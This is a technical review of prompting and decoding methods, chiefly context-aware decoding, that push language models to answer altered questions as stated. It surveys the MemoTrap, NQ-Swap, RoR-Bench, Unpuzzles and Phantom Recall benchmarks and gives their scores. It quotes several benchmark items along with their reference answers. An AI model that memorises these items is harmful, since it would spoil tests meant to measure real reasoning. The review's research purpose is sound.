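# Decoding and prompting methods that make language models answer the question as stated

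## How a learned prior can win over the words of a question

Large language models sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one the user asked. Altered proverbs are the simplest case. For example, a user asks for a quote that ends in the word "early" and supplies the opening, "Better late than", but the model writes "never". *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) includes this example from MemoTrap, a collection of such proverb tasks. Two LLaMA models from that year gave the requested ending on only about a quarter of the tasks.

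Models make the same mistake on puzzles. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the horse's name is Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) pairs it with a version in which the cowboy leaves on Monday, so solving it only requires counting the days. A reply that gives the horse's name answers the old riddle instead of the stated problem, meaning the question as worded. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) recounts how the statistician Colin Fraser collected many early cases by posting slightly changed versions of familiar problems. Newer models still make this mistake. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant does better by switching doors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant in which staying is right, and several models still recommended switching.

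Developers can try to train the habit away, or they can use cheaper methods that leave the trained model unchanged. Prompting methods change the input text, and decoding methods change the rule that picks the output words. How a model arrives at "never" helps explain why either might work.

### From a prompt to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

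p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² (about 7.4) times as probable. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. In both cases the chosen token is added to the text and the model runs again, until the answer ends.

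Shi and colleagues distinguish two sources of knowledge behind these scores, the context and the prior. The context is an instruction, document or condition in the prompt that should settle the answer. The prior is what the model would tend to write from its training without that context. In the proverb task, the context is the request for "early", and the prior is whatever the model would write after "Better late than" alone. In another of their examples, the model is given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and is asked how many there were. LLaMA answered two, which Shi and colleagues attribute partly to outdated training data.

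The context can greatly change a model's probabilities without changing its answer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that without the instruction "never" has a logit of 8 and "early" a logit of 1, which gives odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favor of "never". The instruction lowers "never" to 6 and raises "early" to 4, so the odds fall to about 7 to 1. Greedy decoding writes "never" in both cases, so the output doesn't show that the instruction had any effect.

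In at least one model, the more strongly a prior favours a word, the more often the model produces it despite an instruction not to. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 one-word completions and forbade the natural answer in each. A fifth of them were idioms such as "Spill the ___". Rana first measured the probability of each forbidden word without the ban. When that probability was below 0.2, the model still produced the word in 5% of samples after it was banned; when it was 0.8 or more, the model did so in 44%. Individual prompts varied widely around this trend, and banning a word is not quite the same task as asking for a different one.

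The order of the prompt matters too, because most current text generators use causal attention. In each layer of a model, attention updates the internal vector for each token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Causal attention adds a mask that blocks every connection from a token to later ones, as *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning* (2023) explains. The proverb therefore cannot affect the vector for "early" in the instruction, because it comes later in the prompt. The last token of the prompt can draw on everything before it, but the model computed each of those earlier vectors without information from the tokens that followed. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, note that a query with the context before the question often performs differently from one with the question first.

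Many models now write out step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. As the model generates each later token, it can use all the working it has written so far.

### Attention weights are not the same as answering the question

"The model did not pay attention to the instruction" can be a claim about the attention weights just described, or it can mean that the answer did not fit what the user asked. Researchers understandably confuse the two, since it would be convenient if the weights explained the behaviour. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) looks for such a link by averaging the weights on the words that state a prompt's constraints while the model writes, once with a chain of thought and once without.

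Rana's measurements suggest that we shouldn't assume a link between attention to an instruction and obedience to it. Among prompts with a strong prior, the average attention weight on "Do not" when answering was 0.006 whether the model broke the rule or obeyed it. The weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it obeyed, and the weight on the question was 0.211 and 0.213. These are averages over many attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), so they could hide differences in a few decisive heads. The effect on the scores did differ in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the feed-forward blocks, which process every token separately, pushed harder toward the forbidden word when the model broke the rule.

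An attention head can put a high weight on a word and still make the model less likely to output it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study of prompts whose text contradicts a fact from training. In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the later half of the network largely determined whether the model gave the prompt's answer or the one from training. The most active of these heads all attended strongly to the word that the prompt had supplied, but some of them used that attention to lower the word's logit.

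The behavioural meaning is the one that matters to a user, and it determines whether a method for getting a model to answer the stated problem has succeeded.

### Three faults behind one wrong answer

"Never" in place of "early" could come from any of three faults, and they call for different remedies.

The model may encode the altered detail too weakly in its internal vectors for later layers to use it. Causal attention could cause this, because the model processes a small word early in a puzzle before it reaches any text showing that the word is decisive. The best evidence on whether the detail is encoded comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. For documents that contradict what a model learned in training, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) found no sign of the conflict in the early layers,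 while *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) could detect it in the middle layers of Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B. So weak encoding is probably not the usual problem when a document plainly contradicts a learned fact, though it may be when a single word changes in a long puzzle. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

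The model may instead encode the detail, but the prior outweighs it, as in the invented logits above. This fits 40% of the failures in Rana's data, where the prohibition cut the forbidden word's probability by more than 0.1 but the model still wrote the word. In another 33%, the prohibition barely changed the probability. In the remaining 27%, the prohibition raised the probability, apparently because naming the word primed the model to write it.

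A cleaner example is a question that circulated in February 2026, which asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, yet most models said to walk. The question is not an altered puzzle, and it leaves the need for the car unstated, but a habit (short trip, so walk) again competes with the requirement that should decide the answer. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open models and measured the log-odds of "walk" over "drive", which are on the same scale as a difference between logits. They ran a trip to a coffee shop for comparison. If the need for the car governed the decision, the log-odds would favour "drive" by the same amount at every distance. Instead, in every model, they changed with distance much as they did for the coffee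 shop, but were lower by an average of between 2.0 and 10.1. The need for the car therefore shifted all seven models towards driving, but six still chose "walk" at short range and switched to "drive" only when the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose "drive" at every distance, because it only weakly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. These results describe how the answers depend on the wording, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism inside the models.

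A model may also register the detail and then discard it as a mistake, which shows up in its written reasoning. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle about breeding rabbits in which the pair is "permanently infertile", so the correct answer is that the population never grows. A reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought) dismissed the literal reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be temporarily infertile, and went back to the familiar Fibonacci sequence. When another prompt stated outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the classic exercise of moving discs between pegs, the model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

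Jang and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the failure is misreading. A second model checked whether the first fifteen paragraphs of each attempt reflected the altered conditions, by comparing them with the steps of a reference solution. On the altered puzzles, 96% of attempts by the open model Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode passed this check, but only 38% of those reached the right answer. On altered competition mathematics the pass rate was lower, 77%, so misreading could explain more of the errors there. Although the check is loose, the puzzle figures make it hard to attribute most of the errors to misreading.

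It is harder to tell whether the prior outweighed the changed words or the model dismissed them as a typo. A model whose prior already favours the Tower of Hanoi might write "typo" to justify the answer it was going to give anyway. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the typo explanation on pairs of simple Chinese-language problems, one original and one with a changed condition. It added an instruction that guaranteed the problem was correct and asked the model to follow its literal meaning. Without the instruction, scores on the altered problems were on average 52 points below scores on the originals. With it, they were 47 points below the same baseline. Models may rarely take the changes for typos, or the prior may have outweighed the guarantee too.

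Each fault suggests its own family of methods:

- For poor encoding, rereading (putting the same question in the prompt twice, word for word) and restating (having the model rewrite the question before answering). With a second copy, every token of the original gains what *PARTREP* (2026) calls an "echo", which can attend back over the full context.
- For outweighing, contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of next-token scores and favours what one has and the other lacks. In the best-known form, one set comes from the same prompt without the context, and the method subtracts it.
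- For dismissal, warning prompts, which add an instruction that the question may differ from a familiar one or that the model must take it literally.

This matching is a rough hypothesis, since a second copy of a question might add weight to a detail that the model had already encoded well. But its predictions can be tested. Contrastive decoding should not help with a detail that has no effect on the next-token probabilities, because it can only enlarge an existing difference; Shi and colleagues point out that no setting of their method changes the output in that case. It should make the result worse in cases like Rana's 27%, where the instruction had pushed the score the wrong way. If dismissal were the main fault, telling the model that the question contains no typo should recover most of the lost accuracy, but it did not in Yan and colleagues' test.

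### Overcorrection

All these methods push a model toward the literal prompt, which is sometimes wrong. This push causes a new error called overcorrection, which takes three forms.

NQ-Swap, a test that replaces the correct answer in a source text with a random name, counts the model as correct if it repeats that name. This is a reasonable way to check whether a model uses its context, but it also rewards behavior that is undesirable when the context is wrong, such as repeating a web page's false claim that Argentina won the 1994 World Cup.

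A model can take an obvious typo too literally. Yan and colleagues include only a few problems that give the price of pears and ask for the price of apples, because a reader could reasonably take the mismatch for a typo. A shopper who typed the wrong fruit wants the calculation done rather than to be told that information is missing, and Yan and colleagues ask for a remedy that avoids "being too harsh on typos".

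A model can also treat an ordinary question as if something were wrong with it. One of the unaltered problems in the same collection describes a coin game with a stranger, lists the payouts and asks whether the game is fair. When the prompt included the guarantee of correctness, Gemini 2.0 Pro replied that fairness depends on the definition and that the problem gave none, so it could not answer. It also falsely claimed that the problem had not asked about fairness.

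A score on altered questions alone will miss this, because a model that recommends driving every time gets the car wash question right without taking account of the car. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, a couch too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. With no added instruction, ten models still chose the action that the removed requirement would have called for in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. Li and colleagues then asked one of the models, DeepSeek R1, to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the prompt was unavailable. Its accuracy hardly changed when the requirement applied, but its errors rose by 31 percentage points when the requirement was absent.

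## The tests: altered proverbs, swapped facts and altered puzzles

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on altered proverbs, documents with a swapped fact, and altered puzzles. The tests also score answers differently, so 40% on one can be a worse result than 25% on another.

### Altered proverbs

MemoTrap, also written memo-trap, began as an entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, who ran the contest and describe it in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, including one to Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu for MemoTrap. One of MemoTrap's 936 items is an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". On a random sample of at least 50 items, crowd workers agreed with the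 intended answer every time.

The contest's scorer compares the probabilities the model assigns to "heavy" and "fonder", without having the model write anything. It marks the item correct if "heavy" is more probable, so guessing gets 50%. One weakness is that a model that favours "fonder" might be starting a longer ending that still finishes with "heavy". McKenzie and colleagues suggest putting a full stop after each option to rule this out (the item they print already has one).

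In most families of models, accuracy fell steadily as the models grew. GPT-4 scored below 50%, and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Training models to follow instructions did not reliably prevent this. In a related task, where the model has to repeat a sentence without correcting its typo, accuracy fell more steeply with size in two families that had received such training.

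Accuracy did not always keep falling as models grew. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran memo-trap on four sizes of Google's PaLM. Accuracy was 54.6% with 1 billion parameters, 33.5% with 8 billion, 31.0% with 62 billion and 40.2% with 540 billion. They speculate that the smallest model can neither recite the proverb nor follow the instruction, that the mid-sized models can only recite, and that the largest begins to follow the instruction instead of reciting. The largest PaLM was still ten points worse than guessing, and GPT-4's later result shows that not all large models improved. When the prompt included a worked example with written reasoning, the largest PaLM reached 82.5%, although in that test it had to write out its answer.

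In later papers, the model usually writes the ending itself and is scored on the last word. In *IRCAN*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that five open models gave the requested word on 20% to 27% of items. Llama-3-8B scored 20.26%, slightly below the older LLaMA-2-7B at 24.52%. These scores are lower than PaLM's but not directly comparable, because guessing almost never succeeds when the model can choose any word in its vocabulary.

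Shi, Jin and colleagues also counted how often each model gave the usual ending, which they call the stubbornness rate. For Llama-3-8B it was 53.30%. On about another 26% of items, or a third of its failures, the model wrote neither the requested word nor the usual one. A method could therefore raise a memo-trap score partly by fixing mistakes unrelated to the prior.

Memo-trap is still in use. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) ran it on six open base models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. Base models are not trained to follow instructions, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current assistant would handle the same proverb.

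### Swapped facts

NQ-Swap starts from Natural Questions, a collection of real questions that people typed into Google, each with an answer found on Wikipedia. In the procedure, which comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), software keeps only the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. It then replaces every mention of the answer in the supporting passage with another entity. In an invented example, the question asks who wrote *Dracula*, and every "Bram Stoker" in the passage becomes "Marie Curie". The test counts "Marie Curie" as correct. *AdaCAD* (2024) describes a version with about 4,000 items, and *CoCoA* (2025) uses a set of the same size.

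The swap leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, so the text about *Dracula* might still describe the author as an Irish theatre manager. A model that answers "Bram Stoker" could be relying on such clues as well as on its memory.

A wrong answer on a swapped passage may not come from the model's prior. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which a question-answering model received several passages per question, some or all of them altered. With a quarter of the passages altered, the model gave the original answer 67.35% of the time and the substitute 9.51%. With all of them altered, and without any corrective method, it gave the substitute 68.12% of the time. None of its errors, about 32% of answers, was the original answer. Other models do fall back on memory, as LLaMA did when it miscounted Argentina's World Cups.

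### Altered puzzles

Yan and colleagues built their collection, RoR-Bench, from brain-teasers and children's reasoning puzzles that leading models could already solve. Seventeen annotators changed a condition in each puzzle. They were asked to make the new version require a different method, have only one reasonable answer and look as much like the original as possible. The collection contains 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, all in Chinese. One text problem asks when two cars will meet if they start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h (after about 2 hours 18 minutes). The altered version changes a single Chinese character so that the cars drive away from each other, and the correct answer is that they never meet.

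Many of the image problems use well-known optical illusions. One shows a column of shaded diamonds and asks whether the whole figure seems to get darker from top to bottom, while the altered question asks about each diamond separately. GPT-4.5 Preview scored 91.23 on the original image problems and 17.89 on the altered ones.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) introduced Unpuzzles, a set of 97 well-known puzzles, each paired with a version that a small edit has made trivial. In one of the original puzzles, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third switches every third one between open and closed, and so on, which leaves 10 open. In the trivial version, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open. A Gemini model answered 10 to both versions.

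*PHANTOM RECALL* has fewer puzzles but more versions of each, with 149 variants of 25 originals. In one standard puzzle, an ant on each corner of a triangle picks a direction at random, and the solver has to find the probability of a collision, which is three quarters. In a variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered three quarters.

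The table gives untreated scores, as percentages, for a few of the models in each test. *PHANTOM RECALL* describes accuracy on its originals only as near-perfect.

| Test | Model | Originals | Altered | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoR-Bench, text | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.46 | 22.66 | 63.80 |
| RoR-Bench, text | OpenAI o1 | 86.08 | 29.87 | 56.21 |
| RoR-Bench, text | GPT-4o | 72.91 | 21.26 | 51.65 |
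| Unpuzzles | DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Unpuzzles | OpenAI o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |
| Unpuzzles | GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Phantom Recall | OpenAI o3 | near-perfect | 59.73 | about 40 |
| Phantom Recall | GPT-4o | near-perfect | 29.53 | about 70 |

The text of the Unpuzzles paper gives o3's gap as 9.1 points, which does not match the scores in its table. The newest model tested here, o3, came out in April 2025, so these gaps are not direct evidence about current models.

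The size of the gap depends on the test. DeepSeek-R1 loses 64 points on RoR-Bench and 28 on Unpuzzles, although its scores on the two sets of originals are almost the same. The 32 altered text problems in RoR-Bench that have no solution explain little of this difference. Models rarely say that a problem has no solution, and DeepSeek-R1 got only 3.13% of these right, but its score on the other 126 altered problems is still only about 28%. The language, the kind of edit and the marking could also contribute.

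The selection of items also widens the gaps. RoR-Bench uses originals that models could solve. Writers for Unpuzzles were told to check that large models still got the altered version wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the resulting scores don't measure how often a model would fail on an altered puzzle not chosen for its difficulty. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, each original has about six variants, so a single puzzle with an unusually strong prior can account for several failures.

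### Where the decisive words are

The best-known form of contrastive decoding requires a prompt that the model can still complete after a developer removes the decisive text. This is possible in memo-trap, where the decisive text is the instruction, and in NQ-Swap, where it is the passage.

An altered puzzle rarely allows this. In another RoR-Bench problem, a boat that makes 15 km/h in still water spends 8 hours drifting downstream on a 3 km/h current, and the solver has to work out how long the return trip takes. The boat drifts 24 km and comes back at 12 km/h, so the answer is two hours. OpenAI's o1 calculated the distance as if the boat had sailed downstream under its own power, and answered 12 hours. Removing "drifting" would roughly restore the familiar problem, but a developer would already have to know which word mattered.

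Some puzzles contain no removable word. In one puzzle from Unpuzzles, chameleons come in three colours. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the solver has to say whether all of them can end up the same colour. The original has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and the answer is no. The altered version has 15 purple ones, which can pair off with the 15 yellow ones, so the answer is yes. Deleting the new number leaves an incomplete question. The locker puzzle was altered by deleting part of the original.

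The tests also differ in how much work remains once the model has taken the alteration into account. In memo-trap it has to write a word that the prompt supplies, and in NQ-Swap it has to copy a name, but in a puzzle it still has to solve the new problem. With a method that only gave the altered words more influence, a model might score almost perfectly on the first two tests and still get many puzzles wrong.

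### Marking the answers

Li, Chen and Tong score both memo-trap and NQ-Swap by exact match, so the output must be identical to the answer in the context. This is easy to apply and suits answers of a word or two, but it gives no credit to a model that points out the mistake in a swapped passage.

People often have to mark puzzle answers by hand, because some answers are strategies rather than numbers. Four annotators shared the marking for Unpuzzles and discussed the ambiguous cases. Three people judged all 149 variants for *PHANTOM RECALL*.

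A correct final answer can still rest on recited reasoning. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but by adapting the proof for the original. It showed that the proof no longer rules out an all-maroon ending, and did not point out the simpler fact that the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off. Malek and colleagues found assumptions or steps carried over from the original puzzles in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions to the altered ones. These included 13 of the roughly 19 solutions with the right answer, so by this measure the answer scores overstate how well the model reasoned.

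Using a second model as the judge saves labour but can introduce the same fault the test is meant to measure. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o and had to tell it that the problem and the reference answer were certainly correct and not to question them. Without that instruction, the judge would object to the altered problem instead of marking the answer.

The evidence on how well such judges work is mixed. The automatic judge in *PHANTOM RECALL* agreed with human markers about 96% of the time. Malek and colleagues got much worse results from the four models they tried as judges of Unpuzzles. GPT-4o rejected between 65% and 80% of the correct answers, depending on which model had written them, and o1 rejected between 22% and 43%. All four judges accepted few wrong answers. (The paper calls the rejections "false positives", but reading them as rejections of correct answers fits its remark that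 automatic marking gives a conservative estimate of performance.) If GPT-4o was similarly strict on RoR-Bench, the scores for altered problems there are too low. It may not have been, because the judges of Unpuzzles had to approve the reasoning as well as the conclusion, while the RoR-Bench judge was told to look only at the conclusion.

Some items have more than one defensible answer, which no marker can fix. Yan and colleagues translated the car problem into English as driving in "opposite directions", which also describes two cars approaching each other, as GPT-4.5's output noted. The ambiguity does not explain every failure, since o1 still got the problem wrong when the wording had the eastern car driving east and the western car driving west.

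A riddle in *PHANTOM RECALL* is harder to defend. On a hot day, in heavy rain, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge and without getting any fur wet. The reference answer is that the dog is bald. This explains only the fur, while the answer to the familiar version, that the river is frozen, explains only the crossing. *PHANTOM RECALL* rewrote 43 of its more open-ended variants to narrow the choice, and the solver of this one must now say which of the two explanations is more likely. The ants puzzle has a similar problem, because a careful reader might well take the odd phrase "Randomly pick the clockwise direction" for a slip.

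### Recovery

A method that adds ten points to a score of 20 has achieved something different from one that adds ten points to a score of 85. Recovery allows for this by measuring the improvement as a share of what was available:

recovery = (treated − untreated) / (ceiling − untreated)

The treated score is the score with the method, and the untreated score is the score without it. Recovery is zero if the method doesn't change the score and negative if it makes the score worse.

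Untreated, DeepSeek-R1 scores 22.66 on the altered RoR-Bench problems. If a prompt raised that score to 40 (an invented figure), the gain would be 17.34 points. Recovery would be 22% (17.34 / 77.34) with a ceiling of 100, or 27% (17.34 / 63.80) if the ceiling were the model's score on the original problems, 86.46.

The right ceiling depends on the test. For memo-trap, 100 seems fair because people agree on the answers and the task needs no skill beyond following the instruction. For altered puzzles, the score on the originals is a rough ceiling that makes some allowance for what the model can't solve in any version. It may be too high, since a model can recite the answer to a famous puzzle, or too low, especially when the altered version is easier. If GPT-4o solved every altered puzzle in Unpuzzles, its recovery measured against the originals would be 144%. A better ceiling there might be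 the score on versions that put the same trivial problem in an unfamiliar setting, which Malek and colleagues wrote for 64 of the puzzles. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, the only available ceiling is 100, which even a perfect reasoner probably wouldn't reach because of items like the bald dog.

Recovery also becomes unstable when the gap is small. For o3 on Unpuzzles, with accuracy on the original puzzles as the ceiling, one more correct answer closes almost 8% of the gap, so two methods that differ by one or two puzzles could look very different.

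### Why ordinary questions have to be part of the test

Blunt rules can earn points on these tests, just as always recommending the car gets the car wash question right. A model that answered "no solution" to every text problem in RoR-Bench would get the 32 unsolvable problems right and score 20% on the altered set, within three points of DeepSeek-R1. On memo-trap, a decoder that always chose the less likely of the two endings would raise the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 31% to 69%. But the same rule would usually make the model choose "heavy" over "fonder" when the user wanted the ordinary proverb.

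Scores on the paired originals show some of this. When Yan and colleagues guaranteed that the problems were correct, Gemini 2.0 Pro rose from 20.89 to 31.89 on the altered versions but fell from 81.90 to 44.43 on the originals. The gain closed 18% of the initial gap between the two sets, while the score on the originals dropped 37 points. But the originals are famous puzzles, where the model's prior is usually right and it can score well by reciting. A method could leave those scores intact and still lower scores on unfamiliar questions, so the ordinary set needs to include some unfamiliar questions too.

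## Context-aware decoding: subtracting what the model would say without the context

Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to weaken the model's habitual answer. For each new token, it runs the same model with and without the context, then favours the tokens that the context made more likely. Shi and colleagues tested it on unaltered questions as well as on altered proverbs and swapped facts, so their results give some evidence of whether CAD harms answers to unaltered questions as well as whether it corrects habitual answers to altered ones.

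### Deriving the rule

CAD takes a prompt with two parts, a context c and a query x. In the proverb task, c is the instruction to write a quote that ends in "early", and x is "Better late than". Let y be the text the model has written so far, which is empty at the start.

The run with the context gives each token i in the vocabulary a probability p(i | c, x, y). The run without it uses only the query and the text so far, and gives p(i | x, y), which Shi and colleagues treat as the model's prior. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio:

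r(i) = p(i | c, x, y) / p(i | x, y)

A ratio of 10 means the context made the token ten times as likely, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the context and the token, a standard measure of how strongly two things are associated.

A decoder that simply picked the highest ratio would often write nonsense, because a token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a ratio of 1,000. CAD instead uses the ratio to adjust the probability that the model gives the token with the context:

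p_CAD(i) ∝ p(i | c, x, y) × r(i)^α

The symbol ∝ means the decoder rescales the results to add up to 1. The contrast strength α sets how much the ratio counts. When α is zero, the last factor is 1 for every token, which gives regular decoding.

The same rule is simpler in logits. Write z⁺ᵢ for the logit of token i with the context and z⁻ᵢ for its logit without. Taking logarithms turns the product into (1 + α) log p(i | c, x, y) − α log p(i | x, y). Within one run, the logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. These constants don't affect how tokens compare, so they disappear when the decoder rescales:

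p_CAD(i) = softmax[(1 + α) z⁺ᵢ − α z⁻ᵢ]

The expression in brackets also equals z⁺ᵢ + α(z⁺ᵢ − z⁻ᵢ). CAD measures how far the context moved the score, then moves it further in the same direction by α times that amount.

Greedy decoding or sampling then works as usual, except that the decoder adds the chosen token to the text in both runs.

### The proverb by hand

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "never" has a logit of 3.0 and "early" 2.0 with the instruction, and 5.0 and −1.0 without it. The instruction lowers "never" by 2 and raises "early" by 3, but "never" still has the higher logit, so greedy decoding picks it.

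Under CAD, the score of "never" is (1 + α) × 3.0 − α × 5.0, or 3 − 2α. The score of "early" is (1 + α) × 2.0 − α × (−1.0), or 2 + 3α. The two scores are equal when α is 0.2.

| α | Score of "never" | Score of "early" | Odds between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 to 1 for "never" |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | even |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 to 1 for "early" |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 55 to 1 for "early" |

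The crossing point is the lead that "never" still has with the instruction, divided by how much the instruction reduced that lead. Here the lead fell from 6 to 1, so the crossing point is 1/5. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for any pair of tokens. On its scale, regular decoding is 1 and this example would cross at 1.2.

With α = 1, CAD therefore reverses the choice between two words whenever the context has removed more than half of the habitual word's lead. With α = 0.5, the context has to remove more than two thirds of it. If the context has barely changed the scores, only a very large α would change the answer.

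### The 2023 results

Shi and colleagues tested two model sizes from each of the OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 families. Only the FLAN-T5 models had been trained to follow instructions. They used α = 0.5 for summarizing news articles and α = 1 for memo-trap and NQ-Swap, where they found that a stronger contrast worked better. The baseline was greedy decoding. Scores below are exact-match percentages, and recovery, in brackets, uses a ceiling of 100.

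| Model | Memo-trap | NQ-Swap | Unaltered NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 32.5 → 44.5 (18%) | 18.8 → 36.9 (22%) | 29.2 → 32.2 |
| OPT 30B | 28.4 → 41.0 (18%) | 14.7 → 29.0 (17%) | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo 3B | 22.5 → 47.3 (32%) | 19.1 → 41.2 (27%) | 31.9 → 39.9 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 37.1 → 57.3 (32%) | 16.1 → 36.8 (25%) | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 23.8 → 57.1 (44%) | 11.7 → 36.7 (28%) | 22.3 → 33.6 |
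| LLaMA 30B | 25.8 → 50.6 (33%) | 9.6 → 37.7 (31%) | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 69.2 → 72.2 (10%) | 71.4 → 73.3 (7%) | 81.8 → 80.3 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 → 88.7 (37%) | 73.0 → 77.1 (15%) | 85.5 → 82.5 |

Every model improved on both conflict tests. The best result was LLaMA 13B's on memo-trap, where more than half of the errors still remained. FLAN-T5 11B gained only 6.7 points on memo-trap, but it had few errors to fix, so the share it fixed was the second highest.

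The NQ-Swap gains are harder to interpret. With CAD, LLaMA 30B scored 37.7 on the swapped passages, well above the 23.8 it scored on the *unaltered* ones with regular decoding. Resolving conflicts between passage and memory shouldn't by itself raise the score above 23.8, so CAD must also have fixed other kinds of errors. A correct name inside a longer sentence counts as wrong under exact match, so some of the gain may come from shorter or cleaner answers.

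Shi and colleagues also tested CAD on seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and report that the gain on memo-trap and NQ-Swap grew with model size. They suggest that larger models rely more on their prior and so benefit more when CAD subtracts it. This fits the original memo-trap results, in which larger models did worse. But the trend is weak among the larger models. From OPT 13B to OPT 30B, the gain on memo-trap hardly changed (12.0 and 12.6 points), and the gain on NQ-Swap fell from 18.1 to 14.3. On memo-trap, the smaller GPT-Neo and LLaMA models gained more than the larger ones.

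### Later tests on proverbs and swapped facts

Other researchers have since found smaller gains on memo-trap. In *IRCAN* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), CAD raised accuracy from 20.26% to 39.66% for Llama-3-8B and from 24.52% to 44.56% for LLaMA-2-7B, removing about a quarter of each model's errors. Gemma-2B's accuracy rose only from 23.24% to 24.52%.

The subtraction did weaken Gemma's prior. With CAD, the model gave the usual ending on 21.96% of items, down from 35.82%. But it mostly replaced that ending with a word other than the requested one, and the share of items on which it wrote neither word rose from 41% to 54%. Making "never" less likely is not enough if the instruction has done little to make "early" more likely.

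Li, Chen and Tong found a different pattern in 2025, using α = 1. On the proverb endings, Gemma-2B rose from 26.5% to 37.1% and Llama-3-8B from 24.5% to 33.1%, but LLaMA-2-7B rose only from 26.6% to 28.6%. LLaMA-2-7B gained 2 points in this paper and 20 in the other, while Gemma gained 11 in this paper and 1 in the other. Neither paper explains the difference. Differences in prompt wording or in how the researchers extracted the last word could matter as much as the choice of model.

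The models in that study could produce the requested word much more often than they did with CAD. Li, Chen and Tong's own method, which rescales the output of a few attention heads selected with four example items, reached about 75% accuracy on the same proverbs with all three models. However, it requires access to the model's internals and some tuning.

CAD's effect on swapped facts depends heavily on the set-up. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Monti and colleagues, 2024) tested CAD on passages made with the same swapping procedure as NQ-Swap, with five worked examples in every prompt and α set to 0.5. Llama 65B scored 59.25% without CAD and about one point more with it. The other three models, including FLAN-T5 11B, lost between 1 and 4.5 points with CAD. Worked examples show a model what form the answer should take, which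 may be why CAD helped so much less than in 2023.

But formatting can't explain all the gains. In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) counted an NQ-Swap answer as correct if the expected name appeared anywhere in it, so answering in a long sentence didn't lower the score. CAD still raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 60.62% to 74.21% and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 76.11% to 84.70%, eliminating about 35% of each model's errors.

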